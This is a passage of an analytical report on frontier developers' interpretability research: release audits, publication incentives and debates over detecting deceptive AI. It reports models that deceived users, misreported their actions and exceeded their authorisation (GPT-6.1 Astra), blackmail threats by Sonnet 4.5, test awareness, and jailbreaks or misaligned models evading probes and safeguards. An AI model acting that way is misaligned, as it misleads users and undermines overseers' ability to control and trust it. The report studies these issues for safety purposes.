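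The policy has changed since then. According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), the April 2026 version commits Anthropic to publishing risk reports with few redactions and giving private versions to external reviewers. The paper describes OpenAI's framework as tracking categories of severe risk and using outside evaluators. Neither description includes a required interpretability result, and no other developer seems to require one.

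Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The main concern seems to have been the model's hacking ability rather than interpretability findings, since the two independent evaluations that Vishwarupe and colleagues cite were both about cybersecurity.

The Sonnet 4.5 figures show why a pass mark would be difficult to set. If a company could not release a model that misbehaved in more than 5% of the artificial temptations with any pattern suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 would have failed, at 8–9%, but it would have passed if the limit were the older Sonnet 4's normal rate of about 11%. The test is also too small to settle such close cases. If the 100 prompts were a random sample of similar scenarios, nine failures would be consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 16%.

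A company could also improve its result by suppressing the patterns less strongly. A fair rule would have to specify the strength, the scenarios and the method of choosing patterns, and researchers haven't agreed on any of these. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic recommends only that developers make such audits a standard part of safety testing before release. A rule that required an audit but no particular result would be much easier to write, and would at least stop companies from skipping the audit before a rushed launch.

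### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about its work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it tried to use external tools even when doing so could be unsafe.

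Neither report mentions interpretability, nor does Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI may have examined the model's internals without telling reporters, but it didn't need to. If a model repeatedly exceeds its permissions in tests, a company can decide not to sell it without knowing the cause.

Interpretability could be more useful in the next stage. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the decline. OpenAI's earlier work on emergent misalignment addressed a similar question by comparing a model's features before and after harmful training. If the company finds the cause that way and fixes it, interpretability will have helped a later model be released.

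OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't seem to have published anything as detailed as Anthropic's audits. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the chain-of-thought testing in its system cards, which doesn't require looking at a model's activations. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro is much shorter than Anthropic's cards. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi describes it as a brief overview in which Google mentions tests but often withholds the results, and he has the same complaint about parts of Anthropic's 150-page card. With so little detail from Google, readers are unlikely to learn whether Google DeepMind examined Gemini's internals before launch or acted on what it found.

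### Can outsiders check these claims?

Outsiders can check some of the behaviour that Anthropic reports, but not the internal evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent eight days testing an early version of Opus 4.5 before its release. With reasoning switched on, the model mentioned being tested in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. This supports Anthropic's claim that the change in training reduced such remarks at that stage, but it does not confirm that the internal patterns Anthropic suppressed are labelled correctly.

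Anthropic published the pairs of short texts it used for the four patterns made by subtraction, so other researchers can try the same technique on a model with public weights. They can't confirm the 8–9% figure for Sonnet 4.5, because its weights are private.

Vishwarupe and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, want limits of this kind to restrict what researchers may claim. They argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. Under their proposal, anyone submitting a paper to the NeurIPS conference would have to list each claim that a frontier model is safe enough, along with the version tested, the test conditions and the uncertainty. How strong a claim they could make would depend on who could examine the evidence.

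| Access to the evidence | When it applies | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication wouldn't materially increase the risk of harm | A full scientific claim |
| Controlled | Publication would be risky, but independent experts can review the evidence in confidence | A strong claim with stated limits |
| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't feasible | Background information, but no justification for a release |

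The Sonnet 4.5 audit would fit the controlled category. Because it deals with deception, it would probably go to a full panel of five to seven academics and staff from government AI safety institutes. Panel members would have to withdraw if they had worked with the developer in the previous five years. If Anthropic refused the review, it could still describe the audit in a paper but couldn't use it there as evidence that the model was fit for release.

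The proposal's main limitation is that it covers conference papers, not system cards. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect companies to cooperate because they value the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of research papers, but Anthropic has been publishing its release audits on its own website without peer review. Capacity is also a problem, because the trial panel would take at most five papers per conference cycle, while Anthropic alone made seven models generally available in the first seven months of 2026.

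Companies have understandable reasons for keeping some of the evidence private. A model's weights are the product, and anyone who obtained them could try to remove its safeguards. Published test scenarios could end up in training data, and later models might recognise them, which would worsen the problem the Sonnet 4.5 audit set out to study. These reasons don't justify withholding basic results, such as how many patterns the researchers tried and what happened with each. Anthropic published much of this for Sonnet 4.5.

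Even a fairly open company leaves large gaps in what it discloses. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside organisations published their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that key sections of the risk assessment were redacted and that no third party could reproduce the safety claims.

Anthropic could allow a better check without sharing model weights. An outside institute could choose the patterns, the scenarios and the strength of the suppression, then watch while Anthropic ran the experiments on its own computers. The UK AI Security Institute already tests some Claude models before release, so the two organisations would only need to extend those tests from the models' behaviour to their activations.

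## Why do developers publish this research, and why do they withhold it?

The amount of interpretability research a company publishes doesn't necessarily reflect how much it does. Publishing helps a company hire researchers, but it can also give competitors useful insights and give regulators or courts evidence of a product's flaws. Google DeepMind reportedly tightened its publication rules in 2025. It still publishes interpretability research, but outsiders don't know how much it delays or rejects.

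### What companies gain from interpretability

Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for each kind of safety research: reputation, regulation, and whether the work makes the company's products more useful. They left out the values of staff and managers because it was unclear how values would affect the choice between research subjects.

Delaney and colleagues expected interpretability to do little for a company's reputation with customers, because most customers won't notice it. But technical specialists can recognise impressive work, so it helps with hiring. Delaney and colleagues also suggested that Anthropic's interest might come from its own values and history rather than general incentives. That is probably at least part of the answer, since all three companies need to hire researchers, yet Anthropic wrote at least 12 of the 19 papers counted.

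Some recent hiring data fit the idea that openness attracts researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 of these researchers and engineers for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, and a quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic. Zeki's researchers think Google DeepMind's stricter publication rules may have made it less attractive.

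But current and former staff gave Nolan several other reasons for the departures, including rivals' pay offers, low morale, and the chance to own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before they went public. The data cover all research and advanced engineering, so they can't show whether interpretability papers attracted anyone.

Regulation could give a company reasons to publish interpretability research or to withhold it. In 2024, several jurisdictions were considering rules that would require companies to explain AI decisions in some settings. Delaney and colleagues imagine a rule requiring driverless cars to ignore pedestrians' demographic details when planning for a crash. A manufacturer would struggle to show that it complied without knowing what information the car's software used. If such rules are coming anyway, a company that understands its models well has an advantage. But better interpretability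 makes strict rules more practical, which gives a company that dislikes regulation a reason to withhold its research.

Research can also create legal risk. Delaney and colleagues suggest, when discussing models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, that a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if the company demonstrably knew how its product might be unsafe. The same reasoning applies to an interpretability study that finds a flaw in a commercial model. A court might obtain the study even if the company kept it private, but publishing it would make it much easier to find.

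Finally, interpretability could help a company build better products, because it is hard to improve a system that nobody understands. Delaney and colleagues describe this benefit as indirect but possibly significant. Training on human feedback is a precedent. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots much more helpful.

Delaney and colleagues mostly found no incentive that would make companies do much less interpretability research in future. Their forecast is about how much research companies do, so it could come true even if companies published less of it.

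### How safe is it to publish?

Delaney and colleagues say in a footnote that mechanistic interpretability is relatively unproblematic to publish, unlike work that could help attackers, but they give no argument for this. Their view also conflicts somewhat with their point about usefulness, because if understanding a model helps its developer improve it, a published explanation could help competitors improve theirs. Amodei's plan to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage would also be harder if Anthropic published every method.

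Competitors use each other's findings. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, drew on Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet to explain his team's change of direction (*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, 2025). In that study, simple changes to the model's activations worked better than complex methods. Google DeepMind gained a better approach to safety research from this, and Anthropic may well be happy about that. Publishing would more clearly harm a developer commercially if the paper showed how to make a model more capable or cheaper to run.

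The worry about helping attackers may come to apply to interpretability too. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that probes take little enough compute to run every time a customer uses a model. His team had found that a jailbreak can stop a model from refusing a harmful request while its activations still represent the request as harmful. A probe can therefore catch requests that the model fails to refuse. But Nanda pointed out that people hadn't yet had much opportunity to try to break such monitors. Once a probe protects a product, a paper that describes exactly what the probe detects could help attackers get round it.

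A few years ago, researchers wanted to add safety papers to models' training data so that the models could help with safety research. Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's head of AGI alignment and safety, told 80,000 Hours, speaking for himself and not the company, that he thinks opinion has since shifted towards filtering those papers out. One reason is that a misaligned model could evade safeguards more easily if it knew about them in detail. A company can publish its research and still filter it out of its own training data, but it can't filter anyone else's.

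Shah also described a common argument for keeping advances in algorithms from spreading, which is that sharing information with outsiders makes it more likely to leak. He was fairly uncertain about this argument himself. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight* praises DeepMind for avoiding hype and, its author suspects, for leaving some of its research unpublished. It argues that published capability research feeds an arms race. That argument supports withholding interpretability research only where the findings would help someone build a stronger model.

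The risk to a company therefore depends on what the paper describes. A study of a toy network reveals little, while a detailed account of a current product, or of the monitor that protects it, could reveal much more.

### The fall in papers between 2023 and 2024

Strauss and colleagues counted each institution's generative AI papers by year, dividing the credit by authorship. They found some evidence of a broad decline between 2023 and 2024, with the steepest fall, excluding Meta, at Google DeepMind. They suggest Google DeepMind may have deliberately published less for competitive reasons. It was also changing from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Gemini.

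However, output also fell notably at Microsoft and at three universities: Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington. Universities have no chatbots to protect from competitors, so something other than competition probably lowered the 2024 figures. Some of that year's papers may not yet have reached the database. If so, a commercial explanation is needed only for the part of Google DeepMind's fall that exceeds the fall at the universities.

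The decline is in generative AI research overall, but Strauss and colleagues found a notable acceleration in the companies' work on alignment and testing. They describe no such trend for interpretability, so their study doesn't show whether it fell with the total or grew like alignment and testing.

### Google DeepMind's review rules

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review. According to Nolan's summary, the company had also placed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers to stop competitors benefiting. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

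Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. In the reply as Nolan reports it, the company doesn't dispute the embargo.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the chief executive of Iris.ai, which builds AI tools for science, told The Next Web that the rules marked the end of an era of openness. She found it hard to imagine Google DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold, its protein-structure prediction system, so readily again. That may be true of major scientific systems, but it looks too pessimistic for interpretability tools, since Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 eight months later.

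The restrictions reportedly covered more than methods for building better models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays the newspaper's account that the company also held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. An interpretability study of Gemini could easily meet the same objection, because much interpretability work involves looking for faults inside a model.

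Google DeepMind has nevertheless continued to publish safety research. Shah's forum profile lists several posts from April to November 2025. One is about making Gemini 2.5 Flash less prone to flattery and jailbreaks, so the company was willing to publish work on weaknesses in a commercial model, at least when it also had a remedy. Nanda's essays on his team's new direction came out around the start of December, shortly before Gemma Scope 2.

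Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma and not Gemini, but this is poor evidence of secrecy. The first Gemma Scope also covered Gemma, and it came out before the newspaper's report. Outsiders also couldn't use tools for Gemini, because they don't have its weights.

A list of published work can't show what the reviewers rejected or delayed. The rules didn't stop Google DeepMind from publishing interpretability research, but they may have slowed it or steered it away from Gemini.

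### Evidence from 2026

Current and former staff told Nolan that Google DeepMind had become more tightly organised around improving and selling Gemini. Some researchers felt this was displacing long-term science. Such a change could reduce publications even without stricter review, because people working on a product have less time to write papers. The staff were describing the company in general, though, and the change may have affected its interpretability team more or less than others.

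Anthropic's papers from 2026 are good evidence against a general shift toward secrecy, because they describe recent commercial models in detail and include unflattering results, such as Sonnet 4.5's blackmail threats. Anthropic published less often in 2026 than in 2025, but changed priorities and longer papers could explain the drop.

OpenAI's short list for 2026 is harder to explain. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the company named mechanistic interpretability among its safety subteams and projects, so it evidently still does some. It could be doing less than before, publishing a smaller share of it, or putting the results where few people look. The rules reported at Google DeepMind don't show how OpenAI or Anthropic decides what to publish.

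### More papers without more staff

A company's name can appear on more interpretability papers without the company assigning more people to the subject, for example if its staff mentor outside fellows through programmes such as MATS. Nanda alone has mentored about 50 people in four years, according to 80,000 Hours, though he wasn't at Google DeepMind for all of that time.

If a mentor at a company takes 12 fellows a year, and each pair of fellows produces one paper, the mentor co-authors six papers a year. By comparison, Delaney and colleagues' count comes to about seven interpretability papers a year for all three companies together. The company would get credit for all six of the mentor's papers if any author's affiliation counted, for two if credit were split equally among each paper's three authors, and normally for none if only the first author counted.

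Mentoring is useful and may produce research that nobody would otherwise have done. But if a company's paper count rises because its staff are supervising more fellows, its own interpretability team may not have grown.

Co-authorship with other outsiders has a similar effect. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between the five companies and six universities they studied. But dividing credit by authorship reduced the companies' safety total by a third, so people outside the five companies must have contributed a good deal. Most of them presumably worked at institutions the study didn't track.

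Researchers also often move between universities and companies. If a company hires an academic near the end of a project, the paper may come out under the company's name even though a university paid for most of the work.

Open tools add to the research that people associate with a company, even if the company doesn't publish more itself. Delaney and colleagues think academia may be particularly well suited to mechanistic interpretability, because researchers can improve the techniques without using the largest models. University groups could keep writing papers using Gemma Scope for years after Google DeepMind's own team had moved on to other work.

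### What a rise or fall could mean

The same change in a company's total can have several causes, and each would leave different evidence.

| Cause | Why publications might rise | Why they might fall | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of research | More staff and computing power go to interpretability | They go elsewhere | Team size and computing power, year by year |
| Internal review | The company relaxes its rules or clears a backlog | It delays or rejects more papers | Papers submitted, delayed and rejected, by subject |
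| Commercial value | Openness helps with hiring | Findings help to improve or protect products | Methods that appear in products but not in papers |
| Regulation and lawsuits | The company wants to show that it can meet new rules | It fears giving regulators or courts evidence | Whether studies of flaws in its products disappear first |
| Outside contributors | Staff supervise more fellows or join more outside projects | They do less of this | Share of papers led by the company's own staff |
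| Form of publication | Researchers publish more short notes | They combine results into longer papers or system cards | Separate totals for each form |

If a company publishes fewer papers one year, it may be delaying them or rejecting them, and the next year's total can help show which. Suppose a team finishes one paper a month and has always published immediately. If a six-month embargo on all new papers starts in January, nothing comes out until July, and the total for the year is 6 instead of 12. The next year's total is 12 again, because it includes the papers delayed from the first year as well as those finished early in the second. If the company instead rejects half of the papers, the total is 6 in both years. The effect of an embargo at Google DeepMind would be smaller, since its embargo reportedly covered only some papers.

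Comparing the subjects of published papers would also help explain why a company withholds research. If its capability papers fell while its interpretability papers held steady, the company would probably be protecting commercial techniques. If studies of its current products disappeared while work on toy networks continued, fear of exposing flaws would be a more likely explanation. If university papers fell at the same time, the database might be missing papers, and that would need to be checked first.

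The companies could settle much of this by publishing a yearly count of the interpretability papers their staff submitted for review, and how many were approved, delayed and rejected. These figures would not reveal the contents of any paper.

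## Would more interpretability research show better priorities?

Even a complete record of what a company researched, published and withheld wouldn't show whether it should have done more interpretability research. That depends on what interpretability can achieve, and in 2025 people who knew the field well disagreed sharply about it. Amodei wanted developers to invest more. Google DeepMind's team cut back on its main method after a much simpler one outperformed it. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, wanted fewer resources for mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

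### Amodei's case for more

In April 2025, Amodei argued that interpretability research was urgent because AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He found it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He doubted that behavioural tests could substitute for interpretability, because a deceptive model would try to pass them. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI by name to put more resources into interpretability.

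Amodei said Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He himself bet that within 5–10 years, so between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. If he is right about both this and when powerful AI will arrive, the mature tools will come three to nine years after powerful AI does. That gap is a reason to speed up the research and also to fund safeguards that could be ready sooner.

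The 2027 goal will be hard to check. Amodei didn't list the problems, set a detection rate or specify whether "by 2027" means the start of the year or the end. Nobody can count the problems that no method has found, so there is no clear total to measure "most" against.

Anthropic's later research shows mixed progress. Its natural language autoencoders helped AI agents find a planted flaw, but the result covers only one flaw in one small model. Its researchers also don't trust the Jacobian lens to monitor a model on its own. The team's move away from complete understanding could bring the goal closer, since a tool can detect a problem without explaining the whole model.

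Amodei's main practical evidence was an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the exercise, later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well. He concluded that the data were easier to understand without interpretability than his team had realised.

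### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a task that people outside the field care about, which was recognising when a user is asking for something harmful, even if a jailbreak disguises the request. They used a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights.

They trained their classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test set included two jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous prompt in capital letters.

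The team expected sparse autoencoders to do well on the unfamiliar prompts because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The baseline was an ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations at one layer.

The classifiers were scored by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

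No single sparse autoencoder feature could adequately classify even the training prompts. A classifier using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar set. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information when it rebuilt the activations. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations. It scored less than 0.002 below the ordinary probe on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 below it on unfamiliar ones.

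Sparse autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing flaws in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts did so because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected this and similar quirks before the main comparison, so the probe that outperformed the autoencoder used data that the autoencoder had helped improve.

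Smith and colleagues decided to give lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They kept the method as one tool among several and planned to study deliberately deceptive models, models that reason at length, and the differences between versions of a model. They called their own result disheartening but said it wasn't enough to justify the change by itself. Other negative results also influenced them, including those in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), where simpler methods matched several apparent successes of sparse autoencoders. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

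Later evidence supports the same conclusion. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading types of sparse autoencoder on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. A tool can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well and still be largely wrong about what they contain.

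#### What the probe's victory means

Marks thought Google DeepMind had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce a classifier that works better on unfamiliar prompts, so the test was weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in particular. He also doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability when researchers use it only to classify prompts, without examining what it has learned. He therefore saw the result as a simple method outperforming interpretability as a whole, which is worse for the field than one interpretability technique outperforming another.

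A Google DeepMind researcher replied that the size of the gap still mattered, because if sparse autoencoders had found the right concepts, they should have come close to the probe on a task this important.

This disagreement affects the paper counts. This report's definition of interpretability research includes studies of what a probe can read from a model's activations. Marks's narrower definition would exclude much of that work, and a team that moved from sparse autoencoders to probes would seem to have left the field.

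Marks also defended a different use for interpretability. A classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely partly on gender. If every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man, the classifier can't learn from the data that it should ignore gender. A researcher who can see the gender features inside the model can remove them. Marks admitted that deleting gendered words had since worked well on his own test of this idea, so the test was easier than he had expected. The argument still applies to concepts that are harder to delete from the text.

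### Nanda's case against relying on it

Nanda, whose team ran these tests, made a broader argument in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because it should be harder for a model to fake its internal processes than its answers. He now expects neither interpretability nor behavioural testing to provide such safeguards for AI far smarter than people.

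The most serious difficulty he raises is proving that something is absent from a model. Researchers may find a circuit for deception, but they learn little from failing to find one, because their tools miss things and nobody knows how much of a model they would need to understand to rule one out. They also have no known correct explanations to check their own against. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that a particular tool can't read them.

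One reader suggested a way around the first problem. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another reader replied that existing explanations cover at most 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model that researchers have tried to explain. Nanda added that thousands of small rules could each make sense but combine into something nobody foresaw.

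A third reader proposed a lower standard: interpretability need only show whether deception is high and rising or low and falling as models develop. That seems more achievable, but a tool that misses half of a model's deception can track the trend only if it keeps missing about half, and new models may hide deception in different places.

Nanda still wants the research to continue. He favours combining several imperfect defences, with probes that need little compute checking every conversation and methods that need more compute examining the suspicious ones. Interpretability helps even if it is no more accurate than the other methods, as long as it makes different mistakes. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reported that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". In an excerpt from the interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda warns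 listeners not to conclude that companies should massively cut their investment.

Some readers thought even this was too generous. One pointed out that a company may need to convince other people that its model is deceptive, or to use the model safely after discovering the deception. Interpretability doesn't obviously help much with either, which makes it a less attractive area for researchers to work on.

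### Hendrycks's case for less

Hendrycks went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay for the online publication AI Frontiers. He and Hiscott argue that large AI models are complex systems, like the weather, which nobody forecasts by following every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain its behaviour, they say, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. They add that a short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

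Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In a 2020 study, some saliency maps hardly changed when researchers replaced parts of the network with random values, so the maps couldn't have been showing what the network had learned. In 2021, researchers found a neat pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but it vanished when they used another collection of text. Google DeepMind spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the explanation worked less well when the format of the question changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to get fewer resources.

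The argument about size is weaker than it looks, because an explanation doesn't need to cover everything a model does. When Claude answered English prompts in other languages, Anthropic needed to explain only that behaviour, and it found an explanation. The point about unusual cases is stronger, because a safety team can't know in advance which behaviours it will need to explain.

Their judgment of the record also predates Anthropic's audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later models, which influenced how the company trained Claude Opus 4.5. Years of work have therefore produced some benefit, though a modest one. In the interview, Nanda also described a recent trend of researchers using interpretability to do real tasks better than other methods can.

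The newsletter edition of the essay also overstates Google DeepMind's change in priorities. It says the company was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability, but Smith and colleagues' plans show that this was true only of sparse autoencoders, as the website edition says.

Hendrycks still favours one way of studying what happens inside models, called representation engineering. Researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. He helped to develop the approach, so he has a stake in it. Anthropic used a similar technique to find some of the patterns it suppressed in Sonnet 4.5. A company that followed Hendrycks's advice could publish far fewer mechanistic papers but just as many interpretability papers overall.

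### "Detection is not prevention"

The expert panel for the 2026 AI Safety Index raised another objection. In its summary, the Future of Life Institute presents it as a doubt about interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring, but the detailed findings attribute the argument about interpretability to one of the seven reviewers. This reviewer considers interpretability inadequate as a company's main technical safety strategy for three reasons:

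- finding a problem doesn't prevent it;
- a method that finds "most" problems leaves some undetected;
- studying a model's internals draws attention away from how and where people use it.

The second reason closely matches the wording of Anthropic's 2027 goal. The institute advises Anthropic to treat prevention as seriously as interpretability and detection.

Amodei had already partly answered the first reason. He compared interpretability to a medical scan. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix the problems they found, then scan it again to check whether the training had worked. Anthropic came close to doing this between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, although the training only partly worked.

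So detection can lead to prevention if the developer knows how to fix the problem and is willing to delay or change a product. A count of its papers doesn't measure that knowledge or willingness. Detection also doesn't answer the reviewer's third reason, because no scan of a model can show that a hospital has started using it for a purpose nobody tested.

### Harm from products already in use

Strauss and colleagues make a similar complaint about company research in general. They found that it increasingly concentrates on alignment and pre-release testing, while attention to problems that appear after release, such as bias, has declined. They identify gaps in research on medicine and finance, misinformation, persuasive and addictive features, hallucinations and copyright. They propose giving outside researchers more access to data on how AI products behave in use.

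On this view, a company could double its interpretability output and still do nothing about the most neglected problems. A circuit diagram can show how a model produces flattery, but to learn how many users come to depend on that flattery and what happens to them, researchers need records of real conversations and a way to follow the users.

One Index reviewer raised a related concern and argued that some of the largest harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, involve models that were arguably too willing to please users or follow instructions. A company could understand such a model quite well and still sell it.

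Interpretability probes run on customers' conversations could also measure how often a model flatters people or fails to recognise a dangerous request. But this would address Strauss and colleagues' complaint only if outsiders could see the results, and a company might regard them as commercial or legal secrets.

### Is it safetywashing?

Safetywashing, by analogy with greenwashing, means making a company or product look safer than it is. Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used the word more narrowly to mean passing off ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

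They tested dozens of language models on general capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, and combined each model's results into a single capability score. They then calculated how closely this score tracked the results of various safety tests:

capabilities correlation = correlation, across models, between the capability score and the safety test score

Many of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability, so a developer could improve its results on them just by training a more powerful model. Other tests had a weak or negative correlation, which makes them better evidence of safety progress separate from capability. The models tested are now old, so the individual correlations may have changed, but the method would work equally well on newer models.

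The narrow charge doesn't fit most interpretability research, because a more powerful model doesn't come with an explanation of how it works, and larger models are usually harder to analyse. The charge could apply to automated interpretability, where one AI model writes explanations and another scores them. A new explaining model that is better at writing could raise the score without any advance in the method. Researchers could check for this by using the same explaining model when they compare methods.

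The Future of Life Institute reports that its panel criticized companies for "safety-washing", or promoting their products as safer than rivals' when the differences on the largest risks are marginal. That criticism was about risk assessment in general. Better evidence of safety-washing in interpretability would be a company that advertised its findings but ignored them when they were inconvenient, or that claimed more than its papers supported. Anthropic's public summary of its workspace paper does go somewhat further than the paper. But the company has also published findings that make its own models look bad, which suggests that it doesn't publish only for publicity.

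### How each view changes the meaning of a paper count

The same figure can look good or bad depending on which of these arguments a reader accepts.

| View | If a company publishes a lot | If it publishes little |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | It is helping understanding catch up with capability | It should invest more, especially if its models are improving quickly |
| Smith and colleagues | The methods need to beat simple baselines on useful tasks | It may have stopped work on a method that failed |
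| Nanda | It has strengthened one of several defences | This matters less if its other defences are strong |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | It may be wasting resources if the work is mechanistic | It may have chosen a better approach |
| The Index reviewer | The findings need to lead to fixes | Weak prevention would be a bigger concern |
| Strauss and colleagues | Harm from products in use may still go unstudied | The number of studies of deployed products matters more |

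Suppose a company moves half of its interpretability team from sparse autoencoders to probes that check customers' conversations, and its output falls from twelve papers a year to six. Amodei might worry about the drop in papers, while Nanda would probably approve of the move. Strauss and colleagues would want to know whether the company shares what it learns from the probes. To judge the change, an outsider would need to know how many harmful conversations the probes detect, how many they miss, and what the company does about them.
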